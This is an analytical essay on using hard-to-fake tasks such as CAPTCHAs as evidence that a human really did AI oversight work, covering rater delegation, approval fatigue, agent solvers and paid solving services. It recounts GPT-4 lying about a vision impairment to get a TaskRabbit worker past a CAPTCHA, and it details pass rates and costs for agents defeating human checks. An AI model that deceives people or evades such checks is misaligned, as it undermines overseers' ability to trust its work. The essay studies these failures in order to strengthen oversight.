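# Tasks that are hard for AI to fake, as evidence that a human did the oversight

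## What a hard-to-fake task is supposed to prove

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people check, judge or approve what an AI system does, and can correct or stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires it as a main safeguard, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), and AI companies routinely tell users to review what their systems produce. Oversight works only if people do the checking themselves, but they can hand it to a model or approve the output without looking at it.

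One proposed remedy is the hard-to-fake task, which people can do but current models, or people who are not trying, cannot do easily. The best-known example is the CAPTCHA, an automatically generated and graded puzzle that websites use to let people in and keep programs out. Employers have tried long work samples and live interviews for a similar purpose. Some researchers want to plant known errors among the real items a reviewer sees, to test whether the reviewer catches them.

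### Where people enter, and what they leave behind

Much human oversight happens during training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid annotators rank several outputs of a language model. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings, then train the language model further to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly (*Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, 2026). At OpenAI, according to Cox's *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026), a contractor reads a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of generated replies. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. A passage from its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, which ConductAtlas reproduces, mentions preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing as jobs for outside workers.

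People also serve as judges in experiments on scalable oversight, meaning methods meant to let people judge the work of models more capable than they are. To test such a method, researchers show people a model's work and count how often they reach the right verdict. If a judge secretly asks a chatbot for the verdict, the experiment measures the chatbot's accuracy instead of the person's.

After release, the overseer is often the user. An AI agent (a model that carries out multi-step tasks by running commands or operating a browser) can stop and ask for permission before taking an action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did this by default on its individual and team plans until August 2026.

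Oversight work leaves little record of how it was done. A preference label is one choice among a few options, and an approval is a click. The same label can come from a contractor who read both replies twice, from one who picked at random, or from a model that the contractor consulted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a careful reviewer would also have approved nearly all of them. Anthropic still suspects that users approve by reflex, partly because they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. That difference suggests reflex, but people may also find more to object to in a plan.

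Longer written answers used to reveal more about who wrote them. For two decades, online researchers treated careful, coherent responses as a sign of good data. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* argues that they no longer can, because autonomous agents now pass nearly all the conventional quality checks.

How labels are produced affects what a model learns from them. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) re-analysed two datasets of human feedback and dropped the annotators whose answers were highly inconsistent. This flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The dropped annotators may all have been human, and some may have been trying, but their answers did not express a stable opinion.

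### Presence and effort

The statement "a human reviewed this" contains two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The presence claim is that a human, not a model, did the work. The effort claim is that whoever did the work paid honest attention to it.

A rater can pass every identity check without making an effort. In *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), a contractor who had rated outputs for various AI companies admitted either to paying "zero attention to the results" and choosing at random, or to picking the worst answer on purpose.

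Effort can occur without a human present. Claude Code replaced its permission prompts with a classifier, a model that examines risky commands before they run. In a test by Anthropic, the classifier blocked 89% of a set of dangerous commands without anyone looking at them, while paid human testers who saw the same commands stopped 13.6%. Anthropic was using the result to make a product decision, and the testers worked in a mock environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. Both are reasons to discount the result, but the 75-point difference is large enough that the classifier could still be ahead after a large discount.

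Which claims matter depends on what the oversight is for. Someone who wants dangerous commands stopped needs testers who make an effort and have enough skill to recognise the danger, since a tester can read a command closely and still not know what it does. Someone collecting preference data also needs a human to be present, because the data are meant to record what people want and to correct a model's guesses about it, even diligent ones.

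Passing is also evidence only about who did the task itself. A contractor can solve a difficult puzzle themselves and, minutes later, have a chatbot do the morning's ratings.

### How a check fails

The most obvious failure is the stand-in, a model that does the work in place of the person. One of Cox's sources said that among thousands of contractors "tons" had been caught using AI. Survey researchers have the same problem. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) complain that their field lumps together cases that need different evidence and different countermeasures. It is easy for a person to give an agent a link to a survey, but much harder to build an agent that belongs to a survey panel, with its own account and history and no human behind it. *Who Answered This Survey?* similarly distinguishes hundreds of invented respondents from one real respondent who lets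 an agent answer while he watches television. Identity checks would help against the invented respondents but not against the real one, because he is who he says he is.

A person may also do the task with a model's help, using it for translation, wording or advice. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, place this on a continuum with complete delegation, with no clear cutoff. Employers also disagree about how much help to allow in work that would count as human-reviewed. The guidelines that Cox obtained forbid contractors who review other contractors' work to use any AI, even Grammarly or machine translation. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), by contrast, describes building a large preference dataset with a "human verification" stage in which annotators may consult GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and other frontier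 models, within strict guidelines.

A relay passes the human check on to another person, often a paid one. In March 2023, during a safety evaluation, OpenAI's GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, as Agrawal recounts in *Guilty until proven human*. The other person can also be the agent's own user. Rilla and colleagues point out that developers build browser agents to hand control briefly to the user at a CAPTCHA and then take it back. In these cases a human does pass the check but has no part in the rest of the work.

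The last failure is a real person who is not paying attention. Anthropic's engineers call one form of this approval fatigue, in which people stop looking closely at what they approve after enough prompts. Mitchell and colleagues make the general point that the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight. In online research, inattention may well be a bigger problem than AI. Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms and found that differences in the quality of human answers had an effect several times larger than agents or AI help did. Gordon works for Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, and the study favours panels of the kind that Prolific runs. Still, the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data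 Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that other researchers reached the same conclusion about poor answers. A puzzle that only people can solve does not help here, since a person can solve it and still not pay attention to the rest of the task.

### How much a pass is worth

For the presence claim, the strength of a check comes down to a ratio: how often people pass, divided by how often models pass. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio. It multiplies whatever odds held before the check:

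$$\frac{P(\text{human}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{model}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{human})}{P(\text{model})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{human})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{model})}$$

Suppose 900 submissions come from people and 100 from models, so the chance that a given submission came from a model is 10%. If people pass the check 93% of the time, 837 of their submissions get through. If models pass 40% of the time, 40 of theirs get through, and the chance that a passing submission came from a model falls to 40 in 877, or about 4.6%. If models pass 90% of the time, the chance is 90 in 927, or about 9.7%, which is almost the same as before the check.

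An obvious response is to ask for several passes in a row. With three, and assuming that each attempt is independent of the others, the numbers come out like this:

| | Models pass 40% of the time | Models pass 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of one pass | 2.3 | 1.03 |
| Chance of a model after one pass | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| People who pass three in a row | 80% | 80% |
| Models that pass three in a row | 6% | 73% |
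| Chance of a model after three passes | 0.9% | 9.1% |

Repetition makes a mediocre check good but doesn't help a useless one. In both columns, it also turns away a fifth of the honest people. Assuming independence overstates the benefit of repetition, because an agent that can solve one puzzle of a given kind can often solve the next, and then three passes provide little more evidence than one.

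The human-model gap is the difference between the share of people and the share of model attempts that pass, here 53 points and 3 points. It is a handy measure but does not by itself determine the strength of the evidence, which depends mostly on how close the models' pass rate is to zero. A test that 54% of people and 1% of model attempts pass has the same 53-point gap as the test in the left-hand column, but a likelihood ratio of 54 instead of 2.3.

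Very high ratios do exist. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that a detector from Prolific caught all 125 surveys completed by five AI systems, 25 by each, and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Zero misses in 125 is compatible with a true miss rate as high as about 2.4%, so the sample supports a ratio of at least 40 for those five systems.

The starting odds are harder to estimate. Gordon and colleagues found agents behind 11% to 16% of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, close to the 10% in the example, and behind 1% or fewer on every other platform. Even those on Mechanical Turk looked more like old-fashioned bots than language models. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026) used different tests, which 6% to 41% of participants failed, depending on the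 platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

The chance that a failed check came from a model depends heavily on the share of all submissions that come from models. In the example where models pass 40% of the time, 60 models and 63 people fail, so a failed check is slightly more likely to be a person's than a model's. If only 1% of submissions came from models, people would account for about 92% of the failures. Anyone who fires contractors over one failed check should probably do this calculation first.

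Pass rates vary between agents, and the relevant rate is that of the best agent a cheat can find and afford. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, sent nine agents through the same survey, 40 times each. Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which runs in the background, flagged the agents Browser Use and Manus on every run, but never flagged GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash when free browser software was steering them. An average over the nine would mislead, because someone who wants to cheat does not pick an agent at random. If the cheat uses a relay, the relevant rate is the human pass rate, however hard the task is for models.

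### What faking costs

A check deters faking only when an attempt costs more than it is expected to earn. If an attempt costs $c$, succeeds with probability $p$ and earns $v$ if it does, faking is profitable when $pv > c$.

In the survey that Rilla and colleagues used, human participants earned £0.75, about a dollar, for roughly five minutes' work. Manus cost $1.81 per completed survey, so using it would lose money. GPT-4o cost $0.60, Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's agent $0.50 each, Browser Use just under five cents and Gemini 2.5 Flash four cents. Three models with freely downloadable weights ran on a single computer with a high-end graphics card and cost only the electricity. They were slow, with median times between five and ten and a half minutes, but they can run unattended. To break even, GPT-4o would have to get through about 60% of the time and Gemini 4%.

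These figures leave out the hardware and the time it takes to set an agent up, and Rilla and colleagues do not claim to have shown that faking is profitable at scale. According to Rothschild and colleagues, the better panels also track accounts, devices and behaviour from one survey to the next, so an agent has to pass many checks before it earns much. Being caught can also mean losing the account. If that forfeits $L$ in future earnings, the condition becomes $pv > c + (1-p)L$, and for a contractor with steady work $L$ can be much larger than the other terms. Mercor, a company that hires people to review ChatGPT material, told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI.

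That threat deters faking only to the extent that the faking can be detected. According to the guidelines that Cox saw, AI detectors are unreliable and reviewers should judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead of using them. Faking oversight by approving an agent's actions without reading them saves time, so tests that check only whether a person is present won't discourage it.

As models improve and get cheaper, a test becomes weaker evidence and a weaker deterrent. Its lifetime is the time from its first use until available models pass it about as often as people do. At that point the likelihood ratio is about 1, so a pass barely changes the odds. Deterrence can fail much sooner. If an agent costs four cents per attempt, passes 40% of the time and earns a dollar per pass, it brings in ten times its cost as long as nobody bans the account, even though people's pass rate is still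 53 percentage points higher.

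## Text and image CAPTCHAs, 2000 to 2024

In November 1999 the technology site Slashdot ran an online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon wrote a program that voted for their own university thousands of times, and the next day students at MIT wrote one too. MIT won by 124 votes, with 21,156 to Carnegie Mellon's 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues (2003) use the poll in *CAPTCHA* to show why a website might need to know whether a visitor is human. Email providers had the same need, because programs were signing up for thousands of free accounts a minute.

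### A bet on an unsolved problem

Von Ahn and colleagues, who introduced the idea of a CAPTCHA in 2000, define it as a program that generates and grades tests that most people can pass but current programs cannot. The search engine AltaVista already had a similar test with slightly distorted letters, but it was meant only to stop off-the-shelf text-recognition software.

The definition is limited to current programs because nobody can prove that no program will ever pass a test that people pass. On a mechanistic view, the human brain is itself such a program. The paper therefore borrows a method from cryptography. A cryptographer assumes that some mathematical problem, such as factoring very large numbers, is too hard for an attacker, then proves that breaking the code would mean solving that problem. The designer of a CAPTCHA likewise assumes that a problem in AI is too hard. "Hard" here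 means only that no current program solves the problem and AI researchers agree that it is difficult to write one.

Formally, a test is an $(\alpha,\beta,\eta)$-CAPTCHA if at least a share $\alpha$ of people pass it with probability above $\beta$, and if any program that passes it with probability above $\eta$ could be used to solve the hard problem. Only experiments can establish $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

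One of the paper's examples shows how the second condition works. A visitor sees two pictures, the second of them distorted, and has to say whether the second is a distorted copy of the first. Suppose there are $n$ pictures in the pool and some program passes with probability $\eta$. To identify an unknown distorted picture, run the program on it against every picture in the pool and choose at random among those that the program accepts as a match. This finds the right picture with probability at least

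$$\delta=\frac{\eta}{1+2n(1-\eta)}$$

With 1,000 pictures and a program that passes 99% of the time, $\delta$ is about 4.7%, compared with 0.1% for a blind guess. Breaking the CAPTCHA therefore guarantees some progress on the underlying problem, though the guaranteed amount can be small.

This leads to the argument that a broken CAPTCHA is a gain. Either the test holds and websites can tell people from programs, or somebody breaks it and has solved a useful AI problem. Factoring is different, because a fast factoring method is useful mainly for breaking codes. Von Ahn and colleagues expected CAPTCHAs to be broken, noting that many AI researchers thought all such problems would eventually be solved. They argued that this mattered little because a website needs the test to hold only while a visitor is answering it. An encrypted message may have to stay secret for decades, but a program written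 in 2010 cannot go back and open an email account in 2001. Similarly, a passed test in any record of human work remains good evidence if no program could have passed it at the time.

The paper also requires the test's code to be public, so that its security depends on the hard problem and not on a secret. It requires the test to be short because one that takes people a long time is "probably useless for all practical purposes".

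### Distorted text

The first text CAPTCHAs relied on programs being unable to read warped letters. Yahoo used one, designed by the Carnegie Mellon group, to protect its free email accounts. By 2002 Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had a program that passed it roughly 80% of the time. According to *How to Break CaptchaStar*, the attack Mori and Malik published in 2003 solved 92% of EZ-Gimpy puzzles, which showed one word, and 33% of Gimpy puzzles, which showed three. In 2004 Kumar Chellapilla and Patrice Simard broke six more text CAPTCHAs, including ones from Ticketmaster, Yahoo and Google. *Video CAPTCHAs*, a proposal for a different kind of test, mentions break rates as high as 60% for Microsoft's Hotmail.

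The format survived all this because a website could redraw its puzzles faster than an attacker could rewrite a solver. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) tested a solver for reCAPTCHA, the most popular CAPTCHA service. It solved 30% of the early-2008 puzzles and 18% of those from late 2009, while people solved 75% to 90%. News of the solver appeared in mid-December 2009. By late January reCAPTCHA had changed its puzzles again, and nobody updated the solver. *Re: CAPTCHAs* concluded that careful defenders had largely won the contest with automated solvers.

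Whether a test with a 30% break rate is "broken" depends on how many tries an attacker gets. Security researchers consider a CAPTCHA broken if a program can solve it at least 1% of the time, according to MyBroadband's *AI breaks CAPTCHA security* (2017). That threshold makes sense for a website that allows unlimited retries, but Motoyama and colleagues point out that many forums blocked an address after five to seven failures. With six independent tries, a program that solves 1% of tests gets in about 6% of the time, and one that solves 30% gets in about 88% of the time.

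By 2014 the best automated readers were more than 99% accurate. In 2017 the company Vicarious published a paper in *Science* describing a program that was less accurate but needed unusually little training. Vicarious had shown it five examples of each letter, all in a single font. A news report archived by News Sniffer gives its success rates as 66.6% on reCAPTCHA's text puzzles, 64.4% on those of the CAPTCHA maker BotDetect and 57.4% on Yahoo's. Dileep George, the company's co-founder, told WGBH (2017) that earlier attacks exploited weaknesses in one particular kind of CAPTCHA, so slight changes to the puzzle could stop them. Such changes do little to stop a program that can adapt to them.

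George had a product to promote, and Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis had already called text CAPTCHAs obsolete in a 2016 talk, *I'm Not a Human*, citing attacks from 2014 and 2016. Still, the 2017 figures show that passing a text CAPTCHA had become weak evidence of a human, even against a program with little training. People passed reCAPTCHA's text puzzles 87% of the time, which was only 1.3 times the program's pass rate (the likelihood ratio).

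### Audio

Websites offered audio CAPTCHAs to people who could not see the visual ones. Designers expected that programs could not pick out speech from background noise, but as early as 2008 Jennifer Tam and colleagues reported a program that solved up to 71% of audio CAPTCHAs (cited in Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer, *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, 2024).

People did worse than Tam's program. *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023) collected results from earlier user studies. In the two that measured accuracy on existing audio puzzles, people got 39% to 43% right in 2009 and 31% in 2010. These were not the puzzles Tam's program solved, so the numbers don't give an exact ratio, but a pass was probably not much evidence of a human. Any website that kept the audio option did so for accessibility, and accepted weak protection against bots in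 return. By 2018 attackers no longer needed specialised solvers. Polakis, in *In Deep Trouble*, described using ordinary speech-recognition services against audio CAPTCHAs in general, and called it "unrealistic" to keep separating people from bots with straightforward tasks.

### Image grids and the checkbox

Later CAPTCHAs relied on object recognition being hard for computers. One test in the 2003 paper had already used this idea, showing a distorted photograph of an animal and offering twenty names to choose from. Google adopted it on a large scale in December 2014 with a new reCAPTCHA, in which visitors saw a sample picture and nine others and had to select the ones similar to the sample.

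Google intended most visitors never to see the grid. They ticked a box marked "I'm not a robot", and Google's system scored the request in the background from information such as browser characteristics and tracking cookies, showing a puzzle only when the score was low. *I Am Robot* (Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis, 2016) tested both the checkbox and the image puzzles. The researchers' program solved 70.78% of the image puzzles, at 19 seconds each, and 83.5% of a similar test on Facebook. It also passed the checkbox 52,000 to 60,000 times a day from a single internet address. Google changed both the checkbox and the puzzles after the researchers reported the flaws.

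The checkbox was hardly a CAPTCHA in the 2003 sense. Ticking a box takes no ability that programs lack, breaking the test solved no problem in AI, and Google kept the scoring secret. Google relied on visitors having an ordinary person's browsing record, which is evidence about behaviour rather than skill.

Image recognition kept improving. Searles and colleagues cite a 2020 program that solved 85% of reCAPTCHA's image puzzles and a 2021 program that solved 98% of the puzzles from its rival hCaptcha. In 2024, Plesner and colleagues reported a 100% success rate on the second version of reCAPTCHA, using publicly available image-recognition software that can run on a modest computer.

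The 100% figure means that the program got through on all 100 runs in a series, not that it solved every puzzle. In the final set-up it went through an average of 2.7 puzzles per run, and its classifier put the right label first on 82% of pictures. The 70.78% from 2016 was the share of puzzles solved. A program with that rate and three independent tries would solve at least one about 97.5% of the time, so some of the apparent rise from 71% to 100% comes from counting differently. For a website, though, the number that matters is the share of runs that eventually get through. The paper also compares the program with a single human volunteer, who needed 3.5 puzzles on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

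The table gives the lifetime of each format.

| Format | First use | What it relied on | Main published breaks | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 2000 | Reading warped and crowded letters | 92% on one-word and 33% on three-word puzzles (2003); 18% to 30% on reCAPTCHA (tested 2010); 99.8% (by 2014); 67% with little training (2017) | About 14 years for the format, two or three for some early designs |
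| Audio | By 2008 | Hearing speech through noise | Up to 71% (2008) | Probably over by 2008 |
| Image grid (Google) | December 2014 | Recognising objects in photographs | 71% of puzzles (2016); 85% of puzzles (2020); 100 of 100 runs (2024) | About six years |
| Checkbox with background scoring | December 2014 | A normal-looking browser and browsing record | 100% (2016) | Under two years for the first version |

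These lifetimes are rough estimates because studies that tested people rarely used the same puzzles as studies that tested programs. They are also probably too long, since someone may have broken a CAPTCHA before anyone published a break.

The argument that each broken CAPTCHA was a gain for AI research holds up best for the early text puzzles. Mori and Malik wrote their program in response to Yahoo's test and considered it a real advance in text recognition. Progress made for other purposes broke later CAPTCHAs. The 99.8% result comes from work on reading house numbers in Street View photographs, and the 2024 solver used an existing object-recognition model. In any case, a break that advanced AI research still harmed whoever was relying on the test, such as an email provider.

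### People and programs side by side

By 2023 there was enough data to compare people and programs across the common formats. Searles and colleagues inspected 200 popular websites to see which CAPTCHAs they used. Google's reCAPTCHA was on 68 of them, and sliding puzzles and distorted text were on 14 each. The researchers then recruited 1,400 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of ten types, all unmodified from those in use. In the main study of 1,000 people, half knew the study was about CAPTCHAs, and the other half thought they were testing forms for creating accounts.

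| Type | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Programs: seconds | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA checkbox | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |
| Arkose rotation and selection games | 18–42 | not available | not available | not available |

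Wherever both accuracies are known, programs are more accurate than humans. The likelihood ratio is therefore below 1, at about 0.95 for reCAPTCHA's images and between 0.7 and 0.85 for hCaptcha's. Against someone with the best published solver, a pass would be slight evidence that the visitor was a program.

Searles and colleagues measured only the people and took the figures for programs from other papers, some of them years old and about earlier versions of the puzzles, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. Some of the human figures are also based on stricter measures than they appear to be. For distorted text, "accuracy" is how often participants agreed with each other, and it rises to between 73% and 93% when capitalization is ignored. The 71% to 85% for the checkbox appears to be the share of people whom Google let through without a picture puzzle, since the paper gives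 the same two percentages for that share.

Other choices make people's results look better. In a follow-up with 574 participants, 174 gave up before the end, so the main results describe people who were willing to complete ten CAPTCHAs. Participants who thought they were creating accounts were more than twice as likely to quit as those who knew the study's purpose, and they took about 27% longer on average to solve a puzzle.

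The researchers were fairly confident that their participants were human, partly because everyone who finished had solved ten modern CAPTCHAs. They reasoned that this would be harder for a bot, but the data in their own table make that a weak argument.

### Why harder puzzles shut out people

When programs catch up, making the puzzles harder helps only if it lowers the programs' pass rate proportionally more than people's. reCAPTCHA's 2009 redesign did this, cutting one solver's success rate from 30% to 18% when most people could still read the words. Once programs are as good as people at the underlying skill, extra distortion or murkier photographs mostly make the puzzles harder for people. On hCaptcha's difficult setting, human accuracy fell from 81% to 71%, while reCAPTCHA's "most secure" setting made no measurable difference to accuracy. For comparison, people in 2010 could read eBay's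 distorted text 93% of the time.

Some CAPTCHAs are impossible for people to solve. Motoyama and colleagues examined 1,025 CAPTCHAs from major websites by hand and could not solve 16, seven because they were completely unreadable.

The burden also falls unevenly. Von Ahn and colleagues acknowledged at the start that success might depend on a person's first language or on a disability such as colour blindness, and their definition requires only that a share $\alpha$ of people be able to pass. Searles and colleagues found that solving time rose by 0.09 seconds per year of age, so a 70-year-old would need nearly four seconds longer than a 30-year-old. They found no link with education, but *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 real users of reCAPTCHA at a large university, found that education did affect solving time. Its participants found the image puzzles annoying,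 and it recommends abandoning the technology.

A website could instead ask for more puzzles. The 2003 paper proves that repetition can turn any gap between the pass rates of people and programs, however small, into a nearly perfect test, but it barely discusses the burden on visitors. In the 2017 text figures, people passed 87% of the time and the program 67%. At those rates, a website would need close to 50 puzzles per visitor to wrongly reject fewer than 5% of people and admit the program less than 5% of the time, even if every attempt were independent. At the speeds Searles and colleagues measured for distorted text, that is about ten minutes of typing to open an email account.

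Google kept one kind of puzzle that was harder for people than for programs. Sivakorn and colleagues noticed that reCAPTCHA still gave some suspicious visitors difficult distorted text, even though bots could already read it. They attributed this to Google targeting the human workers of paid solving services.

### Buying a human answer

These services are relays run on a large scale. The earliest advertisement for a full-time CAPTCHA solver that Motoyama and colleagues found dates from September 2006, and the bids worked out at about a cent per puzzle. Programs were still poor at many text CAPTCHAs then, so paid solvers were getting round them years before software could read them reliably.

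For a 2010 study, the researchers bought answers from eight services over about four months and signed up as workers for two of them. Customers paid between $1 and $20 per thousand puzzles. Workers' pay fell as the work moved to cheaper labour markets, from $10 per thousand in 2007 to around $1 in mid-2009 and $0.75 in 2010, with some getting $0.50. The hundred highest earners on one job site averaged $106 in December 2009 and $47 the next month, after the site cut its bonuses. Many of the workers seemed to be in China, with others in India, Bangladesh, Vietnam and Russia.

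Seven of the eight CAPTCHA-solving services got 86% to 89% of their answers right, about as often as anyone would, and the median answer took 14 seconds. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that the industry could solve around a million CAPTCHAs a day.

Human solvers also made automated ones uneconomic. A solver with 30% accuracy that cost $10,000 to develop would have to attempt more than 65 million puzzles before it became cheaper than human labour at $0.50 per thousand, and the website would probably have changed its puzzles long before then. The owner of one service told the researchers that he had tried automated solving and that it was "a big waste of time."

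Changing the puzzle barely slowed the workers. In December 2009 Microsoft introduced a CAPTCHA on one of its sites that required visitors to tell cats from dogs. Less than six weeks later, a solving service was selling answers to it for $4 per thousand, double the service's normal price. In the researchers' test, its workers got 46.5% right. Another service, the most expensive of the eight, returned two correct answers to puzzles written in Klingon.

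People who studied this market disagreed about whether CAPTCHAs were still useful. Krebs on Security (2012) concluded that they would remain ineffective against automated sign-ups as long as people would solve them for pennies a day. Motoyama and colleagues thought this was the wrong standard. They saw a CAPTCHA as a small tax, which works if it exceeds the attacker's profit per account. They put the revenue from a spam message at about a thousandth of a cent, so a spammer who pays a tenth of a cent for a new email account has to send about 100 messages to break even. The tax stops the least profitable schemes, and a website can use more expensive defences, such as text-message verification, against the others.

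The cost of getting a CAPTCHA solved is too small to deter people from faking human oversight. Someone who collects a dollar for five minutes of rating or survey work will readily pay a tenth of a cent for a solved puzzle. The solution proves that a human was present for 14 seconds, but that human may be a paid solver on another continent.

GPT-4's use of a TaskRabbit worker in 2023 was a relay of the same kind, except that the model made the arrangement itself. In 2010 a program for opening Gmail accounts in bulk could already send each CAPTCHA to a solving service and type in the worker's answer without any person involved on the customer's side, but a human had set up the program and paid for the answers. GPT-4 dealt with the worker directly. The worker asked whether it was a robot, which was in effect a second check for a human, and GPT-4 passed it with a false excuse. A worker at a solving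 service would have had no reason to ask, because the screen shows only a puzzle and a box for the answer.

The services made some effort to screen their customers. Antigate, one of the cheapest, required visitors to type the name of the Russian prime minister in Cyrillic, apparently to keep out Westerners. ImageToText, the most expensive, phoned new customers to ask whether they had opened an account, and accepted a yes from someone whose voice clearly didn't match the account holder's gender. Neither check would likely stop a current AI agent that could pay.

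## Interactive puzzles and multimodal agents, 2025 and 2026

By 2024, programs could read distorted text and recognise objects in photographs at least as well as people. CAPTCHA designers had already turned to puzzles that take several actions, such as dragging a jigsaw piece into place, clicking icons in a given order or rotating an object to match a picture. From 2025, the obvious way to fake these was to use a multimodal model, a language model that also accepts images. An agent built on such a model receives screenshots of a web page and responds with clicks, drags and keystrokes, so it can attempt almost any puzzle that a person can.

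In spring 2025, people did much better than multimodal agents on interactive puzzles. By mid-2026, most of that advantage had probably disappeared for ordinary puzzles. Researchers still produced wide gaps in 2026 by selecting puzzles that the newest models failed, or by checking the visitor's mouse movements as well as the answer.

### The gap in 2025

*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, May 2025) introduced a set of 225 puzzles of 20 types. The researchers could not collect commercial puzzles, so they made their own in the style of reCAPTCHA and of the games sold by Arkose Labs. They left out distorted text and simple picture classification because basic programs could already solve those. AI agents attempted the puzzles in a real browser. People solved 93.3% of them, and the best agent, running OpenAI's o3, solved 40.0%. Agents running GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 25%,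 and those running six other models solved between 5% and 20%.

At those rates the likelihood ratio for the best agent is 2.3, but o3's 40% pass rate is uncertain. Each agent attempted each type of puzzle once, and nearly all the scores are multiples of 5%, so 40% probably means 8 puzzles out of 20. With so few attempts, o3's true pass rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%.

Three months later, *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, by Teoh, Lin and colleagues, reported a much larger test at the USENIX Security conference. Their solver, Halligan, used an existing multimodal model and needed no adjustment for new kinds of puzzle. It solved 60.7% of 2,600 puzzles of 26 types. Redesigning puzzles, a long-standing defence for websites, creates no extra work for an attacker if the solver can already handle unfamiliar designs.

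Teoh and colleagues also ran Halligan for 30 days inside paid CAPTCHA-solving services. It solved 70.6% of the puzzles, which were all new to it and came from CAPTCHAs in actual use. That is below the 86% to 89% typical of such services in 2010, but high enough that a customer who pays for a human solver may get a model instead.

Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested general-purpose agents on one commercial product, Google's reCAPTCHA v2. The comparison is undated, but it can't be older than the end of September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models tested. The researchers told each agent to try up to five puzzles on Google's demonstration page. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%. There were 75 trials in all, so if each model had 25, Claude beat Gemini by one trial.

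GPT-5 did badly largely because it was slow. It wrote much longer reasoning than the other two before each action, and clicked and unclicked the same squares until the puzzle timed out. All three models did worse on some layouts than on others:

| Share of puzzles solved | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid of nine pictures | 47.1% | 56.3% | 22.7% |
| Grid that replaces pictures after a click | 21.2% | 13.3% | 2.1% |
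| Grid of sixteen squares, with objects crossing several | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.1% |

The first two rows are the best evidence from 2025 that interaction itself made the puzzles harder for agents. Both layouts require the solver to recognise the same sorts of objects, but in the second the pictures change as the solver works. The agents often mistook the change for an error and undid correct clicks. Their pass rates were more than half lower on the second layout than on the first. Google's system chose which layout each agent saw, so the comparison isn't controlled.

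The third layout, in which nothing changes, was even harder for the agents. They couldn't tell where an object ended, and nearly always selected a perfect rectangle of squares. The Roundtable researchers thought this layout was the easiest of the three for a person, but they did not measure how people performed. Their company builds systems for proving that a user is human, so it has an interest in showing that CAPTCHAs fail.

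These results, in which reCAPTCHA still stopped 40% of the best agents, understate how easily it could be bypassed in late 2025. An attacker could also use the specialised program that Plesner and colleagues tested in 2024, which got through on all 100 runs. General-purpose agents were more flexible than that program but worse at this puzzle.

### Precision, order and counting

*COGNITION* (Wang, Li and colleagues, December 2025) tested models on 18 of the Open CaptchaWorld puzzle types with the interaction removed. The models received the picture and the instruction and replied with a short text answer, such as a number or a pair of coordinates. Seven model set-ups averaged 42.3%. GPT-5 did best, with 59.4%, which rose to 60.7% after the researchers rewrote the instructions for each type of puzzle.

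That is about 20 points above o3's score on the full set, but GPT-5 was also the newer model, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from taking away the browser. The scores for each type are more useful. Models did well at choosing an animal, following a path or matching objects. Averaged across the seven set-ups, they stayed below 20% on six types:

- counting the dots on dice
- placing a dot at a described position
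- picking out an area
- clicking objects in order
- selecting the right patches of an image
- rotating an object to match another

Some of the difficulty of "interactive" puzzles in 2025 came from tasks that need no interaction, such as adding up dice. GPT-5's written reasoning often described the correct region or a sound way of counting, but its answer didn't match. In other cases, the point it chose would have looked right to a person but fell outside the automatic grader's tolerance.

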